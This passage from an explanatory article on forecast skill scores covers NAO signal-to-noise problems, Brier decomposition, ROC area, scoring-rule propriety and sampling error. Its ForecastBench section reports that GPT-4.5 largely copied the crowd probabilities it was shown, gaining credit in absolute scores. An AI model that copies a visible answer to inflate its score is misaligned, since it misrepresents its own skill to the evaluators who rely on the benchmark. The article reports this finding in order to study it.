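| 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The ten-run average seems to vary slightly too much, even though its signal is only a third as strong as it should be. Going from ten runs to a hundred also more than doubles potential skill, which no recalibration of the ten-run average could do. Forecasters therefore shouldn't apply a slope estimated from past ten-run forecasts to new hundred-run forecasts. Roberts recommends removing the leftover noise when estimating the signal's variance. In small samples this can give a negative variance or a correlation above 1, and he would report such impossible values as evidence that the data cannot resolve the signal.

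It is also unclear how stable the signal deficit is over time. Using forecasts covering 110 past years, Weisheimer and colleagues found it in parts of the North Atlantic towards the end of the twentieth century but not in the middle decades, and a few extreme winters dominated the estimates. Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, examined forecasts up to 46 days ahead. With 100 runs for each of 80 start dates between 2001 and 2020, the ratio for the winter NAO, averaged over days 16 to 45, was about 1.5. With ten runs for each of 3,120 start dates between 1959 and 2023, the ratio for the daily NAO was about 1 at every lead time. Their estimates allow for ensemble size, so the smaller ensembles do not explain the difference. Part of the paradox in the shorter record may be due to chance, and multiplying the signal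 by 1.5 to correct it could make forecasts for other decades worse.

Correcting the NAO index also leaves the rest of the forecast map unchanged. According to slides from the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP, 2020), the NAO dominates regional climate in reality, but is so weak in the ensemble average that the effect of greenhouse gases dominates there instead. *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply* describes a remedy for forecasts of the coming decade. The researchers first enlarge the swings of the average NAO forecast to match the estimated predictable part of the real NAO. They then keep only the runs whose NAO is close to the enlarged forecast, so that the temperature and rainfall forecasts come from runs with a realistic pattern. They report that this greatly improved predictions of winter climate in Europe and eastern North America.

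Machine-learning forecasts can have the same problem. Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2025), in *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, started GenCast on 1 November of each year from 2004 and ran it to the end of February, holding departures from normal sea temperature fixed. Its forecasts of the winter NAO had a correlation of 0.37 with the outcomes, compared with 0.25 for SEAS5, the ECMWF's physical seasonal model. Only GenCast's correlation was significantly above zero, but with about 20 winters this doesn't establish that GenCast is better. Both models underestimated how much the NAO varies.

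### Language models and the size of effects

In 2024 a team led by Luke Hewitt used the language model GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, and of 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training data. But the predictions overstated the size of the effects.

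Predictions that have no overall bias and a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects do worse than a constant forecast of the average effect if their standard deviation is more than 1.7 times that of the measured effects. Such predictions may still be useful for deciding which of several messages to test. They are dangerous for deciding how many people to recruit, because the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A researcher who relied on a predicted effect twice its true size would recruit about a quarter of the people needed.

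### The potential RMSE skill score

Solar forecasters usually report skill by RMSE, which puts forecasts tuned for absolute error at a disadvantage. Mayer and Yang propose scoring every forecast as if someone had first recalibrated it for squared error. Its RMSE would then be √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the outcomes. The best mixture of the average and the last value has an RMSE of √(1 − ρ²) times the same standard deviation, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes separated by the forecast's lead time. The standard deviations cancel, leaving

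potential RMSE skill = 1 − √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))

If r = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, the score is 1 − √(0.19/0.36) = 0.27. Leaving out the square root gives the MSE version, 0.47. The score is positive only if the forecasts correlate with the outcomes more strongly than the last value does, so it is more informative than r² alone.

Mayer and Yang tested the score on 32,400 sets of forecasts of solar panel output. Each set used a different chain of physical models to convert weather forecasts into next-day power forecasts at 15-minute intervals over a full year.

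| Forecasts | Actual RMSE skill | Potential RMSE skill |
|---|---|---|
| Best set for squared error | 36.1% | 36.4% |
| Best set for absolute error | 33.7% | 36.1% |

The gap of 2.5 points between the two winners looks substantial, given that the worst of the 32,400 sets had an actual skill of 27.3%. The gap nearly disappears in the second column because the two sets contain almost the same information and differ mainly in scale.

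The same property means that forecasts with a large bias, or with far too much or too little variation, can also get high scores. Mayer and Yang warn of this, and several such sets of forecasts scored highly in their test. The score also assumes an ideal correction, fitted on the outcomes being scored. This should inflate the score very little with a year of 15-minute data and only two numbers to estimate, but it could inflate it a good deal with a few dozen outcomes.

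They nevertheless recommend reporting potential skill instead of actual skill for forecasts tuned to another measure. Reporting both would be safer. By the correlations in Yang and colleagues' comparison, Flu Trends had a potential RMSE skill of 0.01 in 2012/13, practically tied with the recalibrated baseline, last week's figure, which has a skill of 0 by definition. Yet the actual RMSE skill of Flu Trends against last week's figure was 1 − 4.45 = −3.45. Readers who saw only the potential skill would not have known that the estimates were unusable as issued.

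### When correlation is the right measure

Correlation suits a user who needs only the order of the forecasts. A charity that can test only five of fifty leaflets wants the five most promising, and it doesn't matter if every predicted effect is twice as large as it should be. Spearman's rank correlation measures order more directly than r does. Neither measure shows whether the forecasts picked the best five, because a high correlation across all fifty can come from identifying the bad leaflets.

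Correlation also suits predictions on an arbitrary scale. A teacher's ratings of pupils from 1 to 10 may predict their exam marks well, but the difference between a rating of 7 and a mark of 64 is not a meaningful error. Errors can be measured only after someone fits a line that converts ratings into marks. Before then, correlation is one of the few ways to tell whether the ratings are worth converting.

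The case for correlation is strongest when a later step will recalibrate the forecasts. Many organisations feed outside forecasts into their own models, which estimate a slope and an intercept from past data. Bias in the outside forecasts then has no effect on the final product, so a supplier who works on removing it instead of finding better information is wasting time. If the organisation compares suppliers by MSE, it could reject the one whose forecasts would be best after correction.

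This defence depends on having enough past pairs of forecasts and outcomes, and on the relation between them staying the same. Flu Trends fails the second condition. In autumn 2009 it captured 74% of the epidemic, so a health department correcting for that shortfall would have divided later estimates of excess illness by 0.74. In 2012/13 this would have turned an estimate 2.68 times too large into one 3.6 times too large. The correlation was high in both periods and did not reflect the change in scale.

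The defence doesn't apply at all if people use the numbers as published. A hospital that opens extra wards when flu reaches 8% of visits would have opened them in 2012/13 on the strength of Flu Trends, although the national figure never passed 6.1%. Users who merely want to rank places can be misled too, because a correlation computed within each place ignores biases that differ between places. These are the totals that Olson and colleagues report for that winter:

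| Area | Squared correlation, week by week | Official total | Flu Trends total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.86 | 34.3 | 71.4 |
| United States | 0.90 | 27.3 | 73.2 |
| New York City | 0.94 | 26.3 | 77.9 |

Flu Trends ranked the three areas in the reverse order of the official data. The true order is uncertain because the differences are small compared with their margins of error, and New York's official figures come from emergency departments instead of doctors' offices. Even so, nobody could have used the high week-by-week correlations to decide which area needed more vaccine.

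## Skill scores for probability forecasts

Forecasts of yes-or-no events can also be informative but badly scaled, as Finley's tornado forecasts were. If "tornado" counts as a probability of 1 and "no tornado" as 0, his average squared error was 95/2,803 = 0.034. Forecasting the overall tornado frequency of 1.8% every time would have given an average of 0.018, so Finley's skill was −0.90. If he had instead forecast the frequencies with which tornadoes followed his two kinds of forecast, 28% for "tornado" and 0.9% for "no tornado", his skill would have been 0.14, the squared correlation that Doolittle calculated. Nobody knew those percentages in advance, but even rough estimates of them would have scored far better than 1 and 0.

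### The Brier score and Brier skill

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an event coded as 1 and its absence as 0. Tippett (2018), in *Understanding Skill Scores*, gives the example of a 72% forecast of El Niño. It scores (1 − 0.72)² = 0.078 if El Niño occurs and 0.72² = 0.52 if it does not. If El Niño follows 72% of such forecasts, they average 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.20. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "event" and "no event", which doubles every score but leaves skill unchanged.)

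The usual baseline is the *base rate* ō, the share of cases in which the event occurred. Forecasting ō every time gives an error of (1 − ō)² in a share ō of cases and ō² in the rest, which averages ō(1 − ō). This is also the variance of the outcomes, so

Brier skill = 1 − Brier score / (ō(1 − ō))

is R² applied to outcomes of 0 and 1.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Murphy published a three-part split of the Brier score in 1973. To derive it, put all cases that received the same forecast p into one group, and let o be the share of them in which the event occurred. By the identity for bias and scatter, the mean squared error in the group is

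(p − o)² + o(1 − o)

Averaging over the groups, weighted by their numbers of cases, gives

Brier score = average of (p − o)² + average of o(1 − o)

The variance of all the outcomes also splits into a part between groups and a part within them:

ō(1 − ō) = average of (o − ō)² + average of o(1 − o)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the within-group part and leaves

Brier score = average of (p − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

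The names of the three terms are *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. Reliability measures the gap between forecasts and event frequencies, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate cases with high event frequencies from cases with low ones. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. Dividing by it gives

Brier skill = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

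Suppose that 12 of 20 high-risk patients have a complication, a rate of 0.6, and 8 of 80 low-risk patients have one, a rate of 0.1. The base rate is 20/100 = 0.2. One doctor forecasts 0.6 for each high-risk patient and 0.1 for each low-risk patient. Another uses the same two groups but forecasts 0.9 and 0.3.

| | Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.1 | Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.05 |
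| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Brier skill | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| r² | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The resolution is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.04 for both doctors, because it depends on how they group the patients and not on the probabilities they assign to the groups. The second doctor's reliability term is 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.05, which is more than the resolution, so her forecasts do worse than giving every patient the base rate. Most of her reliability term comes from overall bias, since her forecasts average 0.42 and the base rate is 0.2. Subtracting the difference of 0.22 from each forecast would raise her skill to 0.24.

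Resolution divided by uncertainty is the skill the forecasts would have if each probability were replaced by how often the event occurred when that probability was forecast. It can't be lower than r², because this recalibration can follow a curve as well as a straight line. Here the two are equal because there are only two forecast probabilities, and a straight line can pass through any two points.

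Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that reliability and resolution are differences between scores, like the miscalibration and discrimination terms that economists use. Recalibrating the second doctor's forecasts lowers their score from 0.17 to 0.12, so the reliability term is 0.17 − 0.12 = 0.05. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.16, so the resolution term is 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04.

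The split can mislead when forecasters use many different probabilities. If every forecast is unique, each group contains one case, so its event frequency is 0 or 1 and the recalibrated forecasts are perfect. Resolution then equals uncertainty, even for a forecaster who picked the numbers at random. Analysts therefore usually sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and treat each bin as a group.

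However, the identity no longer holds when forecasts are binned, because forecasts within a bin differ. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the correct sum also adds the variance of the forecasts within bins and subtracts twice their covariance with the outcomes. If the first doctor's forecasts all go into a single bin, reliability and resolution are both zero, and the three-part sum is 0.16 instead of 0.12. The two extra terms, 0.04 − 2 × 0.04 = −0.04, make up the difference. They also tested 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, against 0.25 for the base rate, but with few bins the three-part sum was up to 25% too high. They recommend counting the extra terms as part of resolution. Siegert's version avoids the mismatch by scoring the forecasts as issued,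 which puts the same terms into reliability. Two reports on the same forecasts can therefore give different values for reliability and resolution.

### Why the ROC area misses miscalibration

In medicine and machine learning, the most common measure for probability forecasts is the area under the *ROC* (receiver operating characteristic) *curve*. Forecasts above a chosen threshold count as warnings, and the curve plots the share of events that received a warning against the share of non-events that did, for every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. Random forecasts have an expected area of 0.5, and the area is 1 when every event had a higher forecast than every non-event.

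For the two doctors, there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 ways to pair a patient who had a complication with one who did not. The patient with the complication had the higher forecast in 12 × 72 = 864 pairs, and the two forecasts were equal in 12 × 8 + 8 × 72 = 672. The area is therefore

(864 + 672/2) / 1,600 = 0.75

The ROC area depends only on which forecast is higher, so it is the same for forecasts of 0.6 and 0.1, of 0.9 and 0.3, or of 0.51 and 0.50. Shifting or stretching the forecasts doesn't change the correlation, and any change that keeps them in order leaves the ROC area the same. Reversing the forecasts, so that the high-risk patients get 0.1 and the others get 0.6, lowers the area to 0.25 but leaves r² at 0.25.

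Peirce's measure of Finley's forecasts has the same limitation. With only one useful threshold, the ROC area is halfway between Peirce's score and 1, which for Finley is (1 + 0.523)/2 = 0.76. A hospital can rely on the ROC area when it has to rank patients for ten intensive-care beds. But a patient deciding whether a 30% risk justifies an operation needs the probability itself to be accurate, and even when the ROC area is high, her true risk may be 10%.

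### Why good probability forecasts can have low skill values

For perfectly calibrated forecasts, the reliability term is zero and resolution equals the variance of the forecasts. Skill can be close to 1 only if nearly all the forecasts are close to 0 or 1, and for most events nobody has enough information to be that certain.

Rare events make the limit severe. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a 5.5% risk of a complication and the other 9,000 have a 0.5% risk, so the base rate is 1%. A doctor forecasts both risks correctly:

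| | Common complication | Rare complication |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the high-risk group | 60% | 5.5% |
| Risk in the low-risk group | 10% | 0.5% |
| ROC area | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Brier skill | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The second doctor has found a group with eleven times the risk of everyone else, which could be very useful for deciding whom to monitor. Her Brier skill is still only 0.02, because even in the high-risk group her forecast is 5.5%, which is far from 1 for each patient who has the complication. Almost all the squared error comes from not knowing which patients will have it. It would be fair to compare her score with another doctor's score on the same patients, but not with the scores of forecasters of common events.

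Seasonal climate forecasts have low values for a similar reason. They usually give the probabilities that a season will fall in the coldest, middle or warmest third of past seasons. If the predicted signal and the outcome are both normally distributed with a correlation of r, and the probabilities are calibrated, Tippett gives this approximation for the average Brier skill:

1 − √(1 − r²)

| r | r² | Approximate Brier skill |
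|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The same expression, 1 − √(1 − r²), gives the RMSE skill of a correctly scaled numerical forecast. The connection comes from the CRPS, which extends absolute error to probability forecasts. For a calibrated normal distribution, the expected CRPS is proportional to the standard deviation. Information that has a correlation of r with the outcome multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 − r²), so the CRPS skill is exactly 1 − √(1 − r²). As Waghmare and Ziegel note, the CRPS also equals the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", added up over every x. Category forecasts use only a few values of x, but Tippett shows that the number of categories makes little difference to a skill score built on those cumulative probabilities. A seasonal forecaster with a skill of 0.13 may therefore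 have the same information as one who reports a correlation of 0.5.

### Skill from the logarithmic score

The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It separates small probabilities much more sharply than the Brier score does. If a rare event occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% have nearly equal squared errors, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 6.6 and 10.0 bits (using base 2). A forecast of 0% for an event that occurs scores infinity, and the forecaster's average score then stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

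For the rare complication, the logarithmic skill score is 0.11 and the Brier skill score is 0.02. For the common complication, the logarithmic skill score is 0.21 for the calibrated doctor and −0.10 for the doctor who forecast 0.9 and 0.3, so the calibrated doctor does better on this score, as on the Brier score.

Many analysts report the difference between the forecast's and the baseline's logarithmic scores instead of the ratio. For calibrated forecasts, this difference is the average information they add to the baseline. Unlike Brier skill, it grows as the categories become finer. In Tippett's normal case, it approaches −½ log(1 − r²), which is 0.21 bits for a correlation r of 0.5.

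### A general R²

The split into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty works for many scores besides squared error. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, build a general coefficient of determination from those parts:

R* = (discrimination − miscalibration) / uncertainty

The numerator equals uncertainty minus the average score S, so

R* = 1 − S / uncertainty

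R* is therefore the skill score whose baseline is the best constant forecast for the score in use. For squared error, the best constant is the mean, and R* is the ordinary R². For the Brier score, R* is the Brier skill score relative to the base rate. For absolute error, the best constant is the median, so R* avoids E1's fault of using the mean as the baseline.

Gneiting and Resin propose R* for checking how well a model fits the data used to build it. On those data, R* lies between 0 and 1 under modest conditions. On new data it can be negative, like any skill score. They recalibrate by isotonic regression, which keeps both the miscalibration and discrimination terms from being negative. The choice of recalibration method affects these two terms but not R*, which depends on them only through their difference.

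The two parts can call for different remedies. In *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Pohle (2020) applied the split to professional forecasts of US inflation and economic growth. Forecasts for the next quarter were much less accurate than those for the current quarter, but he found no sign of miscalibration at either horizon. The forecasters lacked information about the next quarter, and recalibration could not have supplied it. The Bank of England's forecasts of the range of likely outcomes also lost resolution as the horizon lengthened, and they often became more miscalibrated at still longer horizons.

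Analysts could calculate the parts for competing forecasters but had no formal test of whether a difference in one part was larger than chance would produce until Dimitriadis and Puke supplied such tests in 2026. They recalibrate the forecasts with a straight line and derive the joint large-sample distribution of the estimated parts. This distribution has a different form when the true miscalibration or discrimination is zero, so they adjust the tests to cover that case, which can make the tests conservative.

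In surveys, professional forecasters of US inflation usually score better than consumers, but the difference in average score is typically not significant. Testing calibration and discrimination separately shows that the two groups are about equally well calibrated, but professionals are significantly better at telling high inflation from low.

Dimitriadis and Puke also examine a case where looking at calibration alone picks the wrong model. Banks forecast the daily loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. These are the results for three methods applied to a US share-index future, with R* calculated from the parts:

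| Method | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price movements within the day | 0.270 | 1.831 | 5.579 | 0.28 |
| GARCH | 0.148 | 1.638 | 5.579 | 0.27 |
| Past 250 days | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.579 | 0.08 |

The last method takes the loss exceeded on 1% of the past 250 trading days, so it reacts slowly when a crisis begins. It has by far the lowest R*, but it was the only one of the three to pass the calibration test. Banking rules rely heavily on calibration tests, and Dimitriadis and Puke warn that these tests could lead a regulator to accept the worst method and reject the best.

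The general split also lets the analyst choose a better baseline than a constant. Siegert recommends the forecast that people would use if the new one were unavailable. He tested forecasts of average European summer temperature from 1983 to 2009, after removing their overall bias. Their CRPS was 0.138°C, compared with 0.215°C for the distribution of all the summers and 0.179°C for a fitted forecast based on the previous summer. Skill is therefore 0.36 against the first baseline and 0.23 against the second. It is lower against the second because summers were warming and the previous summer's temperature captured part of the trend. Switching to the second baseline reduced resolution by almost half but did not change reliability.

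### When a skill score rewards misreporting

A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports f. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on f, so her expected score is lowest only when she reports q. Absolute error is not strictly proper. Its expected value is q + f(1 − 2q), which is linear in f, so she does best by reporting 0 if q is below one half and 1 if it is above. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that measures of yes-or-no decisions derived from probabilities are not strictly proper either.

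Dividing a proper score by the baseline's error can make it improper. Suppose a forecaster's Brier skill will be calculated over five occasions, with the event frequency on those five as the baseline. Four are over, and the event occurred on one of them. She believes the event has a probability of 0.5 on the fifth. If it occurs, the frequency will be 2/5 and the baseline's score 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it does not, the frequency will be 1/5 and the baseline's score 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A given squared error on the fifth occasion therefore lowers her skill 1.5 times as much if the event does not occur, and she maximises her expected skill by reporting 0.4 rather than 0.5.

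The incentive fades as the number of cases grows, because one outcome barely changes the divisor. If there had been 99 earlier occasions with 20 events, her best report would be 0.49. Murphy proved in 1973 that the Brier skill score becomes proper in the limit of many independent forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery stressed in 2007 that skill scores are in general improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

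Fixing the baseline in advance solves the problem only if the divisor is then fixed too. Suppose the baseline is a frequency of 0.2 from earlier records. Its squared error on the fifth occasion will be 0.64 if the event occurs and 0.04 if it does not, so its total over the five occasions still depends on the outcome. The forecaster's best report is then 0.36, even further from her belief. An organiser can avoid this by dividing by the error expected from the earlier records, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which does not depend on the outcome. A baseline of 0.5 also works, because its squared error is always 0.25.

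Another solution is to subtract the baseline's score instead of dividing by it. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a quantity that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change which report is best. The baseline's score depends only on the outcome as long as the forecaster can't influence the baseline.

Impropriety matters less for comparing forecasters on the same cases after the event, because all their scores are divided by the same baseline score. It matters more when an organiser pays forecasters by their skill scores, or calculates skill separately for many small sets of cases and averages the results.

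### ForecastBench: language models and human forecasters

*ForecastBench* is an ongoing test in which language models estimate the probabilities of future events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and compares the models with *superforecasters*, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The rest are *market questions* from prediction platforms, where a crowd has already set a probability.

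The simplest baseline for these questions is always forecasting 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger used it to interpret the scores at that time. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, so they achieved 1 − 0.081/0.25 = 68% of the possible improvement on the baseline. The best model, GPT-4.5, achieved 60%. This baseline is proper and easy to understand, but very weak. In August 2026, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus found in *The Copier Line* that the crowd's probability was already within 5 percentage points of 0 or 1 on half the market questions. The crowd's Brier score was 0.077, a skill of 69% against this baseline.

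The leaderboard now reports a *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The index is 100% for perfect forecasts and 50% for always forecasting 50%. It is a rescaled skill score. The RMSE skill against the 50% baseline is 1 − 2√(Brier score), and the index is the average of that skill and 1. The superforecasters scored 70.6% when the index was introduced, which corresponds to an RMSE skill of 0.41 and does not mean that they were right 70.6% of the time.

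Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper because it ranks forecasters as the Brier score does. They corrected this claim in March 2026 after two readers objected. With a single question, the square root turns squared error into absolute error, which rewards extreme reports. They calculate that with ten independent questions the best report is very close to the forecaster's belief, and ForecastBench uses hundreds. The rankings didn't need correcting, because the institute takes the square root only after averaging.

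A harder problem is that forecasters have answered different questions. The superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the latest models have answered none of the same questions. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the squared error. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty with a regression that has an accuracy term for each forecaster and a difficulty term for each question, so a question that most forecasters got badly wrong counts as hard. For market questions on the main leaderboard, difficulty is the squared error of the crowd's probability on the day forecasts were due. The adjusted score for these questions is the forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's, and the crowd is a much stronger baseline than a forecast of 50%.

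In Dominus's worked example, the superforecasters' Brier score on the 57 resolved market questions was 0.0830 and the crowd's was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. The leaderboard then adds the crowd's average score over all market questions, 0.0769, and converts the result, 0.0596, to an index of 75.6. Submitting the crowd's probabilities from the due date would give an index of 72.3, but forecasters see only the probabilities from ten days earlier, which would give about 70.9. Three-quarters of the leaderboard entries were no better than that.

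The index can also change while the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because newly resolved questions had raised the crowd's average error. The superforecasters' advantage over the crowd in Brier points did not change.

Scoring forecasts against a baseline is especially important when forecasters have seen the baseline, because they can copy it. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own test models with and without the crowd's probability. Their median index was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and a score of 51.5 is barely better than always forecasting 50%. Bastani and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the probabilities it had been shown, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. A model gets credit for such copying in an absolute score, but almost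 none in a score relative to the crowd.

Subtracting difficulty is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the crowd is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that when the crowd's squared error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two-thirds of a unit, so a set of hard questions makes the average forecaster's adjusted score look too good. The effect is small for the superforecasters, whose adjusted score would change by 0.0006, to −0.0179, if corrected for their mix of questions.

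In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, built by Cassi AI, combines several language models with searches for current information. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, and by August its index on those questions was 76.6, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI, and planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026.

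The comparison still depends on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the comparison is partly an extrapolation from a single exercise in 2024, and that developers can now prepare for dataset questions because their form and sources are public. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but both points are sound.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time, so no such adjustment is needed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 their lead was 20 points. This independent result supports the finding of parity on ForecastBench,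 at least for the best AI systems. A team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12 points.

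## Sampling error and averaging across forecasting tasks

A skill score is an estimate, because it comes from a limited number of forecasts. A different set of forecasts would give a different score even if the forecaster and the baseline stayed the same. When there are few cases, the score is also biased, because it divides one uncertain number by another. Averaging over many tasks reduces the random variation, but it can leave the bias in place and add other distortions.

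### Why two equally good forecasts have negative expected skill

Suppose a forecast and a baseline are equally accurate in the long run, so the true skill is zero. Wheatcroft calculates the expected MSE skill score when someone compares them on N occasions. He assumes that all the errors are independent draws from one normal distribution with a mean of zero, so the forecast's errors are unrelated to the baseline's and to each other. The ratio of the two MSEs then has an F distribution with N and N degrees of freedom, whose mean is N/(N − 2) if N is greater than 2. The expected skill is

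1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2)

If a forecast is as accurate as the baseline in the long run, its average skill score is negative because chance variation in the baseline's MSE can raise the ratio of the forecast's MSE to the baseline's more than it lowers it. The ratio doubles from 1 to 2 if the baseline's MSE happens to be half its long-run value, but falls only to 0.5 if the baseline's MSE is twice that value.

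| Cases | Expected skill | Range containing 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.25 | −2.72 to 0.73 |
| 30 | −0.07 | −1.07 to 0.52 |
| 100 | −0.02 | −0.48 to 0.33 |
| 1,000 | −0.002 | −0.13 to 0.12 |

Each forecast still has an even chance of beating the other. But the expected skill is the same whichever one is the baseline, so with 10 cases each looks 25% worse than the other on average.

In a single comparison, the spread matters much more than the bias. With 100 cases, a forecast that is no better than the baseline will score above 0.2 about 13% of the time. The bias becomes important when someone averages many scores that each come from a few cases, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. If 200 towns each supply 10 independent forecasts, the average skill should be about −0.25 with a standard error of 0.07, which would look like strong evidence that the forecasts are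 worse than the baseline.

Real forecasts and baselines usually have correlated errors, since an unexpectedly high outcome makes both too low. If the correlation is c, the bias shrinks to (1 − c²) times Wheatcroft's figure. With 10 cases and c = 0.8, the bias is −0.09 instead of −0.25.

Wheatcroft also simulated yes-or-no events with two equally good sets of forecast probabilities. The skill scores based on the Brier score and the logarithmic score were biased, but the plain difference between the two forecasters' scores was not. He therefore recommends testing the difference, because someone who resampled the skill score itself would conclude too often that the baseline was better.

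### Testing the difference between two forecasts

The first step is to subtract the forecast's loss from the baseline's loss on each occasion, where the loss is the squared error or whichever score is in use. Here are the squared errors of Forecast A and the constant 14:

| Occasion | Always 14 | Forecast A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
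| 5 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Mean | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

Pairing the losses this way removes the variation from some occasions being harder for both forecasts. If the differences are independent, the standard error of their mean is their standard deviation (dividing by n − 1) over the square root of n, which is 6.77/√5 = 3.03. The mean difference is 2.1 standard errors above zero, but with five cases it would have to be 2.8 standard errors above zero to be significant at the 5% level. A's skill of 0.80 is therefore weak evidence that A is better than a constant forecast.

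The second step is to allow for correlation over time. Forecast errors often come in runs, for example when a model misjudges a whole epidemic, and a run of similar differences contains less information than the same number of independent ones. In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test that allows for this. It divides the mean difference by a standard error that includes the covariances between differences one step apart, two steps apart and so on:

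variance of the mean ≈ (variance + 2 × sum of the covariances) / n

Suppose the correlation between consecutive differences is 0.5 and halves with each further step. The variance of the mean is then three times as large as for independent differences, so the mean from 100 weekly forecasts is about as precise as one from 33 independent forecasts. Some correlation is unavoidable when forecasts are made several steps ahead. If a forecaster predicts four weeks ahead every week, two consecutive forecasts have three weeks of unknown events in common.

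Dimitriadis and Puke applied the Diebold–Mariano test to their forecasts for a US share-index future. The method that used price movements within the day forecast the variance of returns significantly better than GARCH. For the loss exceeded on 1% of days, these two methods had nearly equal scores that did not differ significantly. The method based on the past 250 days was significantly worse than the best method for that loss.

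Resampling in blocks is an alternative that gives a confidence interval for the skill score itself. With 104 weekly forecasts and blocks of eight consecutive weeks, the procedure is:

1. List the 97 overlapping blocks, keeping the forecast's loss and the baseline's loss for each week together.
2. Draw 13 blocks at random, allowing repeats, to make a new series of 104 weeks.
3. Calculate the skill score of the new series.
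4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the scores.

Drawing single weeks would destroy the correlation between neighbouring weeks and make the interval too narrow. Longer blocks preserve more of it but leave fewer blocks to draw from. If the forecasts cover many places, all the forecasts for a given week should be drawn together, because one event can cause errors in every place. Some data have a natural block, such as a flu season, whose weeks share the same viruses and public mood.

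### When the baseline is a special case of the model

Many forecasting equations include the baseline as a special case. For example, an equation that forecasts stock returns as a constant plus b times the dividend yield reduces to the historical mean if b is zero. If the dividend yield is in fact useless, error in estimating b moves the equation's forecasts randomly away from the historical mean and raises their expected squared error. This biases an ordinary test of the difference in squared error against the equation.

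In 2007 Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed adding the squared gap between the two forecasts back to each difference:

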